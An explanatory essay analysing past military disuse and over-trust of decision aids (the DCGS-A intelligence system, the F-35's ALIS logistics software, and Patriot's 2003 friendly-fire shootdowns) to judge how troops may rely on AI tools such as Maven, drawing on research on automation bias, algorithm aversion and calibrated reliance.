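# What past military disuse of automation predicts about reliance on AI decision aids

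## What counts as relying on a decision aid too little or too much?

A decision aid is software that sorts information or recommends a choice that a person may accept or reject. Armed forces have issued such software for decades to rank radar tracks by threat, plan supply convoys, and compare incoming reports with what they know about enemy units. Most of the older aids are rule-based systems, which follow instructions written by their designers. For instance, a rule might label a fast, descending track with no friendly signal as a "missile". Many of the newer aids are machine-learning systems, whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing as rules. For example, an image classifier learns to mark vehicles in drone footage by training on thousands of pictures that people have labelled.

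Soldiers have often ignored, switched off or worked around older aids, and at other times have trusted them too much. It is hard to say whether they will treat newer aids the same way, partly because observers disagree about how they treat them now. Some observers complain that officers do not use the AI tools available to them. An article on US military decision-making from the National Defense University (NDU) treats "adoption, not capability" as the limiting factor. In GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, Jake Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, grants that AI has a growing role in decision support but expects various barriers to slow its wider spread. Other observers complain that officers approve whatever the software produces. Press reports have accused Israeli officers of this, and critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026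 warned that targeting may move too fast for humans to check, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Both complaints can be true of the same army.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. "Use" means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect or underuse, which Parasuraman and Riley say is commonly caused by false alarms. "Abuse" occurs when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with the machine. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

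Disuse and misuse are judgments against a benchmark, so an observer can't identify them just by counting how often people rely on an aid. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), the benchmark is a rational decision-maker, who relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in those cases, and misuse is relying on it when one would do better to ignore it. To apply either term, one has to know how well the aid performs on the task, how well the person would do without it, and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

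Refusing a tool that does not work is therefore sound practice. A logistics officer who abandons a planning program because it loses her data, and returns to a spreadsheet, has adopted a workaround, an unofficial method used in place of the issued system. The spreadsheet may be the better tool. Fielded AI can fall short too. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence’s CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps* (2026), Mario Roberts, chief AI officer for Army Intelligence, said that the Army had deployed AI using an approach it later realised was wrong for that model. Anyone who declined to use it may well have been right, even though they would have appeared in the adoption figures as slow to adopt.

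Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes its two usual forms: errors of omission, where a person does nothing because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. The tendency often does no harm. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that relying on an aid is appropriate in many cases and becomes misuse only where the aid is not reliable enough to justify it.

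Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played the part of a business school admissions officer. Some watched a statistical model forecast how well 15 past applicants had done, some made their own forecasts, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants. Across the five studies, people who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They forgave the model's mistakes less readily than a person's. Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm" for any evidence-based formula or rule, so the finding is not specific to machine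 learning.

The goal is calibrated reliance, which means following an aid when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which they treat as an attitude that guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot but lack the time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that someone may also have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway, which probably happens often in an army. A survey in which soldiers say they distrust AI is therefore poor evidence of how they use it.

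### Four levels of reliance

Even when "relying on" a tool refers only to behaviour, it can mean four things: having access to the tool, working in it, reading its recommendations, or following them. Uptake is the second of these, whether people open a tool and do their work in it. Acceptance is the fourth, whether a person follows a particular recommendation.

Operators can have access to a decision aid without realising that they have a choice about using it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists this failure to recognise both the automated and the manual option among the causes of misuse and disuse. An officer may have an account for years without learning that the program could do half her work.

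The difference between working in a tool and following its advice matters more. The Maven Smart System (Maven) is the US military's data, targeting and command software, which Palantir builds and NATO also uses. All US combatant commands have it, and according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) they are finding uses for it in logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. A supply officer who looks up spare parts in Maven every morning counts as a user but may never see a recommended target. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Where the old program is gone, staff have no alternative to Maven, so opening it is hardly the voluntary use that Parasuraman and Riley meant.

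Checking comes between reading an aid's output and following it. Rubber-stamping is formal human approval without a check that could have changed the outcome. For example, an officer who clicks "approve" on a list without opening the files behind it skips from the second level (reading) to the fourth (following).

Suppose 200 officers at a headquarters have accounts for an AI decision aid. Only 40 use it, an uptake of 20 per cent, while the other 160 keep to their spreadsheets. The 40 include a targeting cell of ten who are short of time and accept 95 per cent of the targets the software nominates. A report that officers shun AI and a report that they wave its targets through could both be accurate. Low uptake might even raise the acceptance rate, if the sceptics are the ones who stay away.

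Experiments find both under-reliance and over-reliance in the same setting. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams in a quiz game could consult two AI systems. One of the strong teams rejected too much good advice, and one of the weak teams accepted too much bad advice. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI. The two examples are single teams in a quiz game, so they are weak evidence.

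The Army Research Laboratory report has an example closer to soldiering. Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. When they saw a program's verdict before answering, their error rate was 0.27 where the program was wrong and 0.13 where it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues count as more misuse than disuse. In companion studies, participants saw the verdict only after answering. They then chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or the program's, and 81 per cent of those who had learned that the program was far better still chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. But the measure changed as well, because the error rates concern acceptance slide by slide, while the 81 per cent concerns a single choice for or against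 the aid. This is close to the difference between acceptance and uptake, so it is not very surprising that the results differed.

### Two officers and a hundred recommendations

Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. An officer decides correctly by accepting a right recommendation or refusing a wrong one. Officer A accepts nearly all the recommendations, while Officer B is wary of them.

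| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 80 | 48 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 15 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 85 | 66 |

By the count of correct decisions A does better. B does worse than someone who accepts all 100 unread, who would score 80.

Good reliance depends on which recommendations an officer accepts, so neither a high acceptance rate nor one that matches the aid's accuracy is enough to show it. Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 recommendations and an officer accepts exactly 80. If these are the 80 right ones, the officer scores 100. If the officer picks them at random, the expected score is 68, from 64 right recommendations accepted and 4 wrong ones refused. In Lee and See's terms, the random picker's trust is well calibrated on average, since it matches the aid's ability, but it has no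 resolution, because the officer does not distinguish strong recommendations from weak ones.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the two failings by comparing a person's results with the best that a rational decision-maker could achieve on the same information. They split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The framework can be applied roughly to the two officers by setting the best possible score at 100. A accepts 95 recommendations, which limits the score to 85 at most. A scores 85, so the whole shortfall of 15 is reliance loss. B accepts 50, which limits the score to 70, and scores 66. B therefore loses 30 decisions by refusing too many recommendations and only 4 by misjudging which ones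 to accept.

Guo and colleagues themselves look only at cases of disagreement. Their reliance level is

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}],$$

the probability that the final decision $a$ matches the AI's recommendation $y^{AI}$, given that the person's own judgment $y^{H}$ was different. If the officer would have picked the same target unaided, approving it shows no reliance at all. Suppose that A had privately disagreed with ten of the 100 recommendations, gave way on five and held out on five. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) has names for the two resulting figures: A's "agreement fraction" is 95 per cent and A's "switch fraction" is 50 per cent. A log of approvals yields the first figure. The second requires a record of what the officer thought before seeing the advice, and a targeting cell has little reason to keep one.

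Researchers also disagree about where acceptance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists three tests in current use. The first counts acceptance as excessive if its rate exceeds the system's accuracy. A fails this test, accepting 95 per cent of suggestions from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time. The second counts it as excessive if people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. A passes, accepting 75 per cent of the wrong suggestions and all of the right ones. The third test again depends on what A would have decided alone.

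So far every mistake has counted the same, which is absurd in targeting. A makes 15 wrong acceptances and no wrong refusals, while B makes 2 wrong acceptances and 32 wrong refusals. If a wrong refusal has a weight of 1 and a wrong acceptance a weight of $c$, A's total is $15c$ and B's is $2c + 32$. The two are equal when $c = 32/13$, or about 2.5. If striking a wrong target is ten times as bad as passing up a right one, A's total is 150 and B's is 52, so the ranking has reversed although neither officer has changed a decision. An officer who never opens the tool passes up all 80 right targets and has a total of 80 whatever the value of $c$. Once $c$ exceeds 24, this officer does better than B too, and it would be wrong to call the abstention disuse unless somebody could use the aid better than B does.

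Whether relying on an aid too much does more harm than relying on it too little depends on the task. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as the worse fault in health work, because a wrong dose harms the patient and caution is usually safe. The same reasoning applies to bombing a building when the strike can wait until tomorrow, but not to missile defence, where a crew that rejects a correct warning may be killed.

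### What the available evidence can show

User counts and licences are evidence of access and, if someone has counted carefully, of uptake, but not of whether anyone reads or questions a recommendation. Adopters' testimony has much the same limits. On the Army War College's podcast War Room (2026), Dan Gregorio and Andy Knight describe how I Corps, a US Army headquarters, introduced Maven in six weeks, and the episode includes the claim that staff processing time fell by half. That claim is about work in the tool and comes from people with a stake in its success. Staff could process work faster whether they checked recommendations carefully or not at all.

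Test reports that record how often a system failed provide part of the benchmark needed to distinguish disuse from a sensible decision not to rely on it. They may also note whether soldiers worked in the system during the trial, but how soldiers behave under supervision is weak evidence of their habits in the field.

In real operations, the evidence for the third and fourth levels is often little more than leaks and insiders' accounts. These can describe how long an officer looked at a file and what they checked. But the people who talk to reporters are not a representative sample of their unit, and outsiders can rarely tell which recommendations were right.

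Only experimenters can routinely measure calibrated reliance, because they know which recommendations were right and can ask for a person's judgment before showing the advice. The main weakness of their experiments is the participants, who were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Experiments also tend to show participants the advice whether or not they would have looked for it. Dietvorst and colleagues did give participants a choice of method, but those participants had at most ten dollars at stake and no commander, colleagues or old spreadsheet to influence their choice.

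## Which older systems did troops reject or work around, and why?

The rejection of two American military systems is unusually well documented. The main problem with DCGS-A (Distributed Common Ground System – Army), the US Army's intelligence system, was that many of its intended users chose commercial software instead. Squadrons use ALIS (Autonomic Logistics Information System) to maintain the F-35 fighter, and they could not abandon it because F-35 policy makes it part of clearing an aircraft to fly. The main problem with ALIS was that squadrons often overruled it, even though they worked in it every day.

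### DCGS-A and Palantir

An intelligence analyst in a brigade headquarters has to find a few relevant reports among a very large number. To help with this, the Army merged 16 older programs into DCGS-A. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016), a test report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, describes how it works. The software takes in feeds from more than 700 sources and sorts each item into one of 12 types, such as individual, vehicle, facility or event. It checks whether the database already has an entry for that person or vehicle, merges duplicates, and connects items that share attributes. An analyst can then search the database, diagram who is linked to whom, or compare entries with targeting criteria and send a proposed target to the artillery's software. The Army did not require DCGS-A to predict what the enemy would do next, which remained the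 analyst's job.

After the system's first operational test, in 2012, DOT&E judged it not effective, not suitable and, partly because of its weak cybersecurity, not survivable. The Army's own testers also criticised it in a leaked memo, which The Register's *US Army's cloud-friendly iPad-ready intel kit DOESN'T even work* summarised. Servers failed and had to restart every 5.5 hours, or about twice in a twelve-hour shift. Operators on the top-secret workstations had a failure every 10.8 hours of active use. A single task could require several open windows, which could freeze the workstation.

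The Pentagon still approved full deployment in December 2012, but of a reduced version that handled only Secret-level material. DOT&E had advised that this version would be at least as good as the ones units already had, which was a low standard and left out what units could buy elsewhere.

By then many soldiers were using other software. In October 2013 five units in Afghanistan, with 613 DCGS-A workstations between them, met Brigadier General Christopher Ballard, a senior intelligence officer in Kabul, to discuss the system. *Army Units in Afghanistan Slam Intel System*, a Military.com story, quotes at length from his leaked memo of 3 November. The 130th Engineer Brigade complained that upgrades erased users' data and that it lost three to five days a month to system problems. The 101st Airborne Division reported that its soldiers arrived with little idea of how DCGS-A fitted into their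 work and spent their time on security duties and in Microsoft PowerPoint. The division relied mostly on ArcGIS, a commercial product, for maps and rarely used DCGS-A's database or link-analysis tools. Its targeting cell used Palantir, a commercial program for finding connections among people, places and events, made by the company that later built Maven.

The memo is good evidence that units worked around DCGS-A but weaker evidence that the system was worthless. The harshest critics, the engineers, ran few of the workstations, since the 101st and the 4th Infantry Division had almost 80 per cent of them. The 4th Infantry Division called DCGS-A "a very powerful tool", according to Defense One's *Army units give thumbs-down to battlefield intelligence system*, but complained that training had taught its soldiers only which buttons to press. Ballard took much the same view and recommended more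 training before deployment.

Soldiers who wanted Palantir could not simply order it. Representative Duncan Hunter, a former Marine, accused Army officials of making it hard for units to get in order to protect the Army's own programme, DCGS-A. General Ray Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, responded angrily at a hearing in April 2013. Stars and Stripes, relaying a Washington Times story, described a confidential report on the dispute by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO noted that DCGS-A took 80 hours of basic training and was still difficult to operate. Special operations forces told GAO that Palantir was highly effective, while the Army replied that Palantir did only about 10 per cent of the tasks soldiers needed.

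The Army's reply does not settle much, because a program that does that 10 per cent well may be more useful than one that does everything badly if a targeting cell spends most of its day on that work.

In *ABORT, RETRY, FAIL?* (2013), three serving officers, Burke, King and Smith, argued that DCGS-A was far more capable than Palantir, which could supplement it but never replace it. They thought DCGS-A's interface was so poor that troops often chose to fight without one of their best tools. In effect, they were describing disuse and blaming the designers for it. But a capability is of little use if the server restarts before an analyst can reach it, and the officers were arguing from experience, without comparing results.

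The best evidence in DCGS-A's favour comes from a later version, which an armoured brigade tried at Fort Bliss, Texas, in May 2015. Testers wrote ten story lines about enemy activity and planted the clues in terabytes of other intelligence, some of it adapted from real combat theatres. In one story line, insurgents were making bombs in a village. The brigade found and destroyed the bomb factory so quickly that the opposing players set up a second, then a third. The brigade's commander said DCGS-A helped produce useful intelligence in hours instead of days or weeks. The brigade did less well against a conventional army. It tracked enemy vehicles correctly but sometimes assigned them to the wrong unit.

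DOT&E now judged the system effective, and suitable if the Army trained its users intensively. Most of the brigade's users had been through two cycles of preparation, which DOT&E equated to 18 to 24 months of training for an average unit. The brigade's intelligence officers thought that DCGS-A needed about as much training as a tank. Users with heavy workloads still had to reboot about every 20 hours. The system had a major failure every 28 hours on average at the brigade's main command post, compared with every 16 hours in the 2012 test. The Army had originally required 160 hours between failures but dropped the requirement after that test.

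The favourable verdict also rests on limited data. The Army's testers collected enough data to assess only 61 of the 113 planned measures quantitatively, and those 61 did not include the key measures of targeting and of how well the software combined reports. The test shows that a very well-trained unit could do good work with DCGS-A, but it does not show that the unit would have done worse with Palantir, because no second brigade attempted the same story lines with Palantir.

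Palantir won its legal challenge over DCGS-A and later won the contract. It had protested when the Army sought a single contractor to develop the system's next version. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018), GAO sided with the Army, deferring to its finding that no commercial product could meet all the requirements. The courts disagreed. According to Justia's summary of the appeal, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the Army had broken the law by failing to determine whether commercial products could meet its needs. The judges ruled on whether the Army had checked, not on whether Palantir's product was better.

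The Army later chose Palantir to replace DCGS-A's data warehouse. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* entry on the 2022 tests of the new component reports that users could not bring in enough data from the required sources to do their missions, and that testers could not determine whether the intelligence it produced was accurate and complete. DOT&E attributed some of the difficulty to the Army's weak management of its data, but the results still lend some support to the Army's earlier argument that Palantir had been popular because it did a narrower job.

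Whether rejecting DCGS-A was disuse depends on the year and the unit. An engineer battalion in 2013 was right to use something else, because it was losing a tenth of each month to faults and had received almost no training. For a brigade as well prepared as the one at Fort Bliss, refusing the 2015 version outright and sorting reports by hand would probably have been disuse. Nobody collected the evidence needed to judge whether refusing it in favor of Palantir would have been disuse too.

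### ALIS and the grounded jets

Lockheed Martin developed ALIS as a single system for F-35 maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training. It works as a decision aid when a squadron prepares an aircraft for flight. Certain parts have electronic records that track details such as how long the part may stay in service. F-35 policy requires an aircraft to be "complete" in ALIS before it flies, meaning that the system holds the record of every such part on board. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground, but the squadron's leadership may decide to fly it anyway.

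At all five American F-35 sites that GAO visited for *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), users said that records in ALIS, the aircraft's logistics system, were often wrong or missing. ALIS would signal that an aircraft should be grounded when maintainers knew that they had fitted the part correctly and the aircraft was safe. One site had between 0 and 400 such problems a week, and its leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 faulty records. Much of the trouble began before the parts arrived. The Pentagon's inspector general found that of 263 spare parts delivered to one site in June 2018, 213 came without the required record. In those cases the software applied its rule correctly but gave a useless answer because the data was missing.

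Maintainers at all five sites tracked information such as inspection deadlines outside ALIS because they did not always trust the data in it. One site estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and manual workarounds, according to an earlier GAO report that Reuters quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *F-35 logistics system to be reinvented and renamed, official says*. That is about 22 people's work, at 2,000 hours a year each.

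Units also lost flying time when they obeyed ALIS. The sites that gave GAO figures had lost between 0.5 and 9 per cent of possible flight hours in a year to problems with the system. But a site that often overrules ALIS will record few lost hours, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the site's data were clean. The Pentagon had no fleet-wide measure of the effect. GAO had earlier attributed the F-35's poor availability largely to a shortage of spare parts, and ALIS may have made only a small difference.

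Maintainers who overruled ALIS were usually right when they had seen the part installed and knew that only its record was missing. Overruling a poor aid in such cases is calibrated reliance, but checking each case is laborious. Suppose a squadron has 400 record problems in a week, one of which concerns a part that has reached the end of its life. If each takes 15 minutes to check, finding that part takes up to 100 hours, and maintainers would be strongly tempted to dismiss the rest unchecked after the first fifty. Users told GAO they worried that people who continually dismiss false alerts may one day dismiss a real one, and that they might overlook something critical in their spreadsheets.

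One commander said that he generally made his maintainers resolve data problems before a flight, but that in wartime he would fly with the gaps and accept the risk. His reasoning is sound in principle, because grounding a safe jet does more harm in a war. But it assumes that the missing records are as harmless as they usually are in peacetime.

Squadrons could drop some parts of ALIS entirely. One was the training application, which tracks who is qualified for which task. None of the five sites used it as intended, and users at four of them had gone back to older systems. In January 2018 an Air Force command formally allowed some squadrons to use the older systems instead, because the application had created so much extra work.

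The Royal Australian Air Force said it had not seen the problems others attributed to ALIS, according to ADBR's *First F-35 ODIN logistics systems enter service*. The article gives no data to check this claim. Lockheed Martin's maintenance staff had supported the Australians when they were starting out, which may have helped. American users also told GAO that ALIS had become faster over the previous five years and that some reports were easier to get from it.

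In January 2020 the Pentagon announced a replacement for ALIS, called ODIN (Operational Data Integrated Network). The new hardware arrived before the new software. *F-35 completes initial deployment of new, improved logistics hardware* (Aerotech News, 2022) reported that F-35 squadrons had received 14 sets of new servers by January 2022, 75 per cent smaller and lighter than the old ones. The servers could run the existing ALIS software, and maintainers in a 2020 trial liked how fast it ran on them, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Inside Defense reported in early 2022 that the programme had expected to field the new software that year but was working on a new schedule. The move to ODIN was still under way in February 2026, when Lockheed Martin received a $47.6 million order that included work on it, according to *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software* (Military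 & Aerospace Electronics, 2026).

In 2014 GAO asked the Pentagon to set performance measures for ALIS. In April 2026 the Pentagon showed that it had them for ODIN, including how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks, and GAO closed its recommendations. This is progress, but it does not show that the parts records are now correct, and a faster server does not supply records that nobody sent. Incomplete data is still a problem elsewhere in the F-35 programme. UA.News' *Pentagon nie śledzi ponad 17 tys. części do F-35*, a Polish-language summary of a recent GAO report, says that in March 2026 a different record system lacked data on more than 17,000 parts, partly because contractors' records were incomplete.

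### Five causes of rejection

The 2015 trial of DCGS-A helps separate the causes of disuse, because one well-trained brigade kept using some parts of the system and abandoned others, and testers investigated several of the brigade's complaints.

The simplest reason troops rejected a system was that it was unreliable. The brigade's human-intelligence analysts, who work with reports from informants and interviews, had a tool that failed repeatedly in the pilot phase. Two of the failures destroyed about 130 hours of work. The analysts asked to use two other programs instead, one of which came with DCGS-A, and found that they hardly missed the first tool's extra functions. It is difficult to call this disuse, because the analysts had tried the tool and lost work to it, and the replacements met their needs.

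A hard-to-use interface can drive people away from software that works. The Army ordered the brigade to use a DCGS-A tool for requesting drones and other sensors. The brigade soon went back to an Excel spreadsheet and DCGS-A's chat program, because a request took minutes that way and over an hour in the tool. In three surveys, users gave DCGS-A average scores of 49 to 50 on a standard usability questionnaire; commercial developers look for at least 70. The surveys came close together and after most of the training, so they could not have detected much learning. The flat scores are therefore weak evidence for DOT&E's suggestion that experience may have made little difference to how usable people found the system.

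Soldiers did take quickly to some Army software. Burke and colleagues give the example of TIGR, a program for recording and sharing what patrols had seen, and credit its intuitive interface, but they offer no figures. People also disagree about which interfaces are intuitive. Burke and colleagues listed Command Post of the Future, a program for following a battle on a shared map, among the awkward programs, but a reader who said he had run training for it replied under their article that a beginner could learn it in less than a day.

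Troops also rejected systems because of bad data, which neither a better interface nor a more patient user can fix. At Fort Bliss, the brigade's weather officer noticed that DCGS-A's forecasts were wrong and used the Air Force's website instead. Contractors later traced the errors to a mismatch in station codes. The Air Force identified weather stations by three letters, but the software accepted only four-letter codes. The officer was right to reject the forecasts, and F-35 maintainers were right to reject a grounding signal that came from a lost record. Both the officer and the maintainers could tell that the output was wrong without relying on the system, which an analyst who sees only what is in the database often can't do.

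Thin training, by contrast, can produce real disuse. Battalion analysts using DCGS-A at Fort Bliss complained that it took hours to bring their database into line with the brigade's. Testers found in a laboratory that the analysts had picked the slowest of four available methods. It opened a new connection for every entry, 951 for one file, while the other methods sent everything over a single connection. A job that took the battalions two hours would have taken 15 minutes with a faster method. Anyone who gave up on DCGS-A because of the delay would have been rejecting it over a problem that a short lesson could have fixed.

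How much training is enough depends on the software. Eighty hours, or two working weeks, would be generous for most programs, but some of the training was needed only because the software had faults. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* entry for 2014 reports 414 lower-priority software problems, each needing a workaround that someone would have to write down and teach. ALIS users told GAO that their lessons were mostly PowerPoint slides. They learned the system on the job, and at one site people had developed individual ways of operating it.

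Users can also be right to distrust an output but wrong about the cause of the fault. The brigade at Fort Bliss believed that DCGS-A sent inaccurate target locations to the artillery. In the few records that DOT&E could check, the locations mostly matched the database to within the expected 500 metres. Delay was a more likely cause, because about half an hour typically passed between a report's arrival and the target message going out, and a truck can drive a long way in that time. The artillery would have been right to doubt the location of a moving target, but replacing the software might not have made that location more accurate.

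The last cause is the availability of a better alternative. Intelligence staff could leave DCGS-A because they had Palantir or ArcGIS, while F-35 maintainers had nothing to replace ALIS and kept using it even when they disagreed with its output. An alternative also becomes more attractive as others adopt it. The 101st's targeting cell said its brigades had chosen Palantir because it was easy to use, but the cell itself chose Palantir because the brigades were already using it. Repairing DCGS-A's servers would have addressed the brigades' reason but not the cell's.

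## Which older systems did troops trust, and when was that trust misplaced?

Ten years before units in Afghanistan complained about DCGS-A, American air-defence crews trusted their system too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of Patriot, a rule-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the software had falsely reported an enemy missile and soldiers acted on the report.

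### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one by features such as speed, position and electronic emissions. The crew mostly see the result, which the control station displays as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes.

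John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley recounts that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where its designers had little reason to worry about hitting friendly aircraft. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and tracks are easier to confuse, so when the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

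That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds they hit, but after the war the Army was pleased with Patriot and, in Hawley's view, complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known hazards of automation and urged Army developers to be cautious with automatic mode, but did not persuade them. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 Army guidance made automatic mode the default.

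### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest public account of the first shootdown. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

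The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile struck the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board instantly.

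The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted set of IFF codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them that the "missile" was a friendly aircraft returning home.

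The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, and the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board listed eight contributory factors and described the crew as fully trained, although its training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

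How long the crew had is uncertain. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. He does not explain this figure, and may have been counting from a later point in the engagement. The British figure of a minute comes from an inquiry with access to witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. With a minute, the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery what it could see, but ten seconds would have left time for little more than accepting or rejecting the symbol on the screen.

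### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired again. According to Hawley, units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, in Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered his batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. Using its own seeker, the interceptor searched for a missile, found none, and hit the F/A-18 instead.

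Central Command gave a different account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and decided that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a third account, from a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

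If Central Command or the Center for Naval Analyses is right, people accepted a wrong recommendation, which is automation bias. If Hawley is right, the director never meant to accept a recommendation and lost track of what his order would do. Teaching officers to question missile tracks would help with the first problem but not much with the second. The second battery's report may also have deserved less weight than it received, because if radar interference created the false track, it could have misled both batteries.

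Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Some operators had doubts. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, describing false missile tracks on the screens and operators wondering whether they were real or a figment of the computer's imagination. These doubts were of little use unless the operators could quickly check whether a track was real.

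### Nine missiles and two aircraft

Trust in Patriot was partly justified. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews would probably have done much worse if they had worked through each interception by hand.

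American Patriot units made 11 engagements, of which nine were correct and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. That is the share of engagements that were wrong, not the share of all tracked objects that the software misclassified. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The error rate was high because there were so few real missiles to engage. If Patriot had correctly engaged 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements.

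The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Even if the software told missiles from aircraft equally well in both situations, crews needed to be more suspicious of a missile warning in 2003 than during a mass attack, and nothing on their screens would have shown that.

### What Hawley found

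In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the shootdowns had happened. He wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the investigation files, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. They mostly blamed decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

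One of these decisions was to automate whatever could be automated and leave the rest to the crew. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation", which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley mean by abuse. The designers paid little attention to what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. The crew's main task was to watch a screen for hours and then recognise, within seconds, the rare occasion when the software was wrong, which people do badly even when they try hard.

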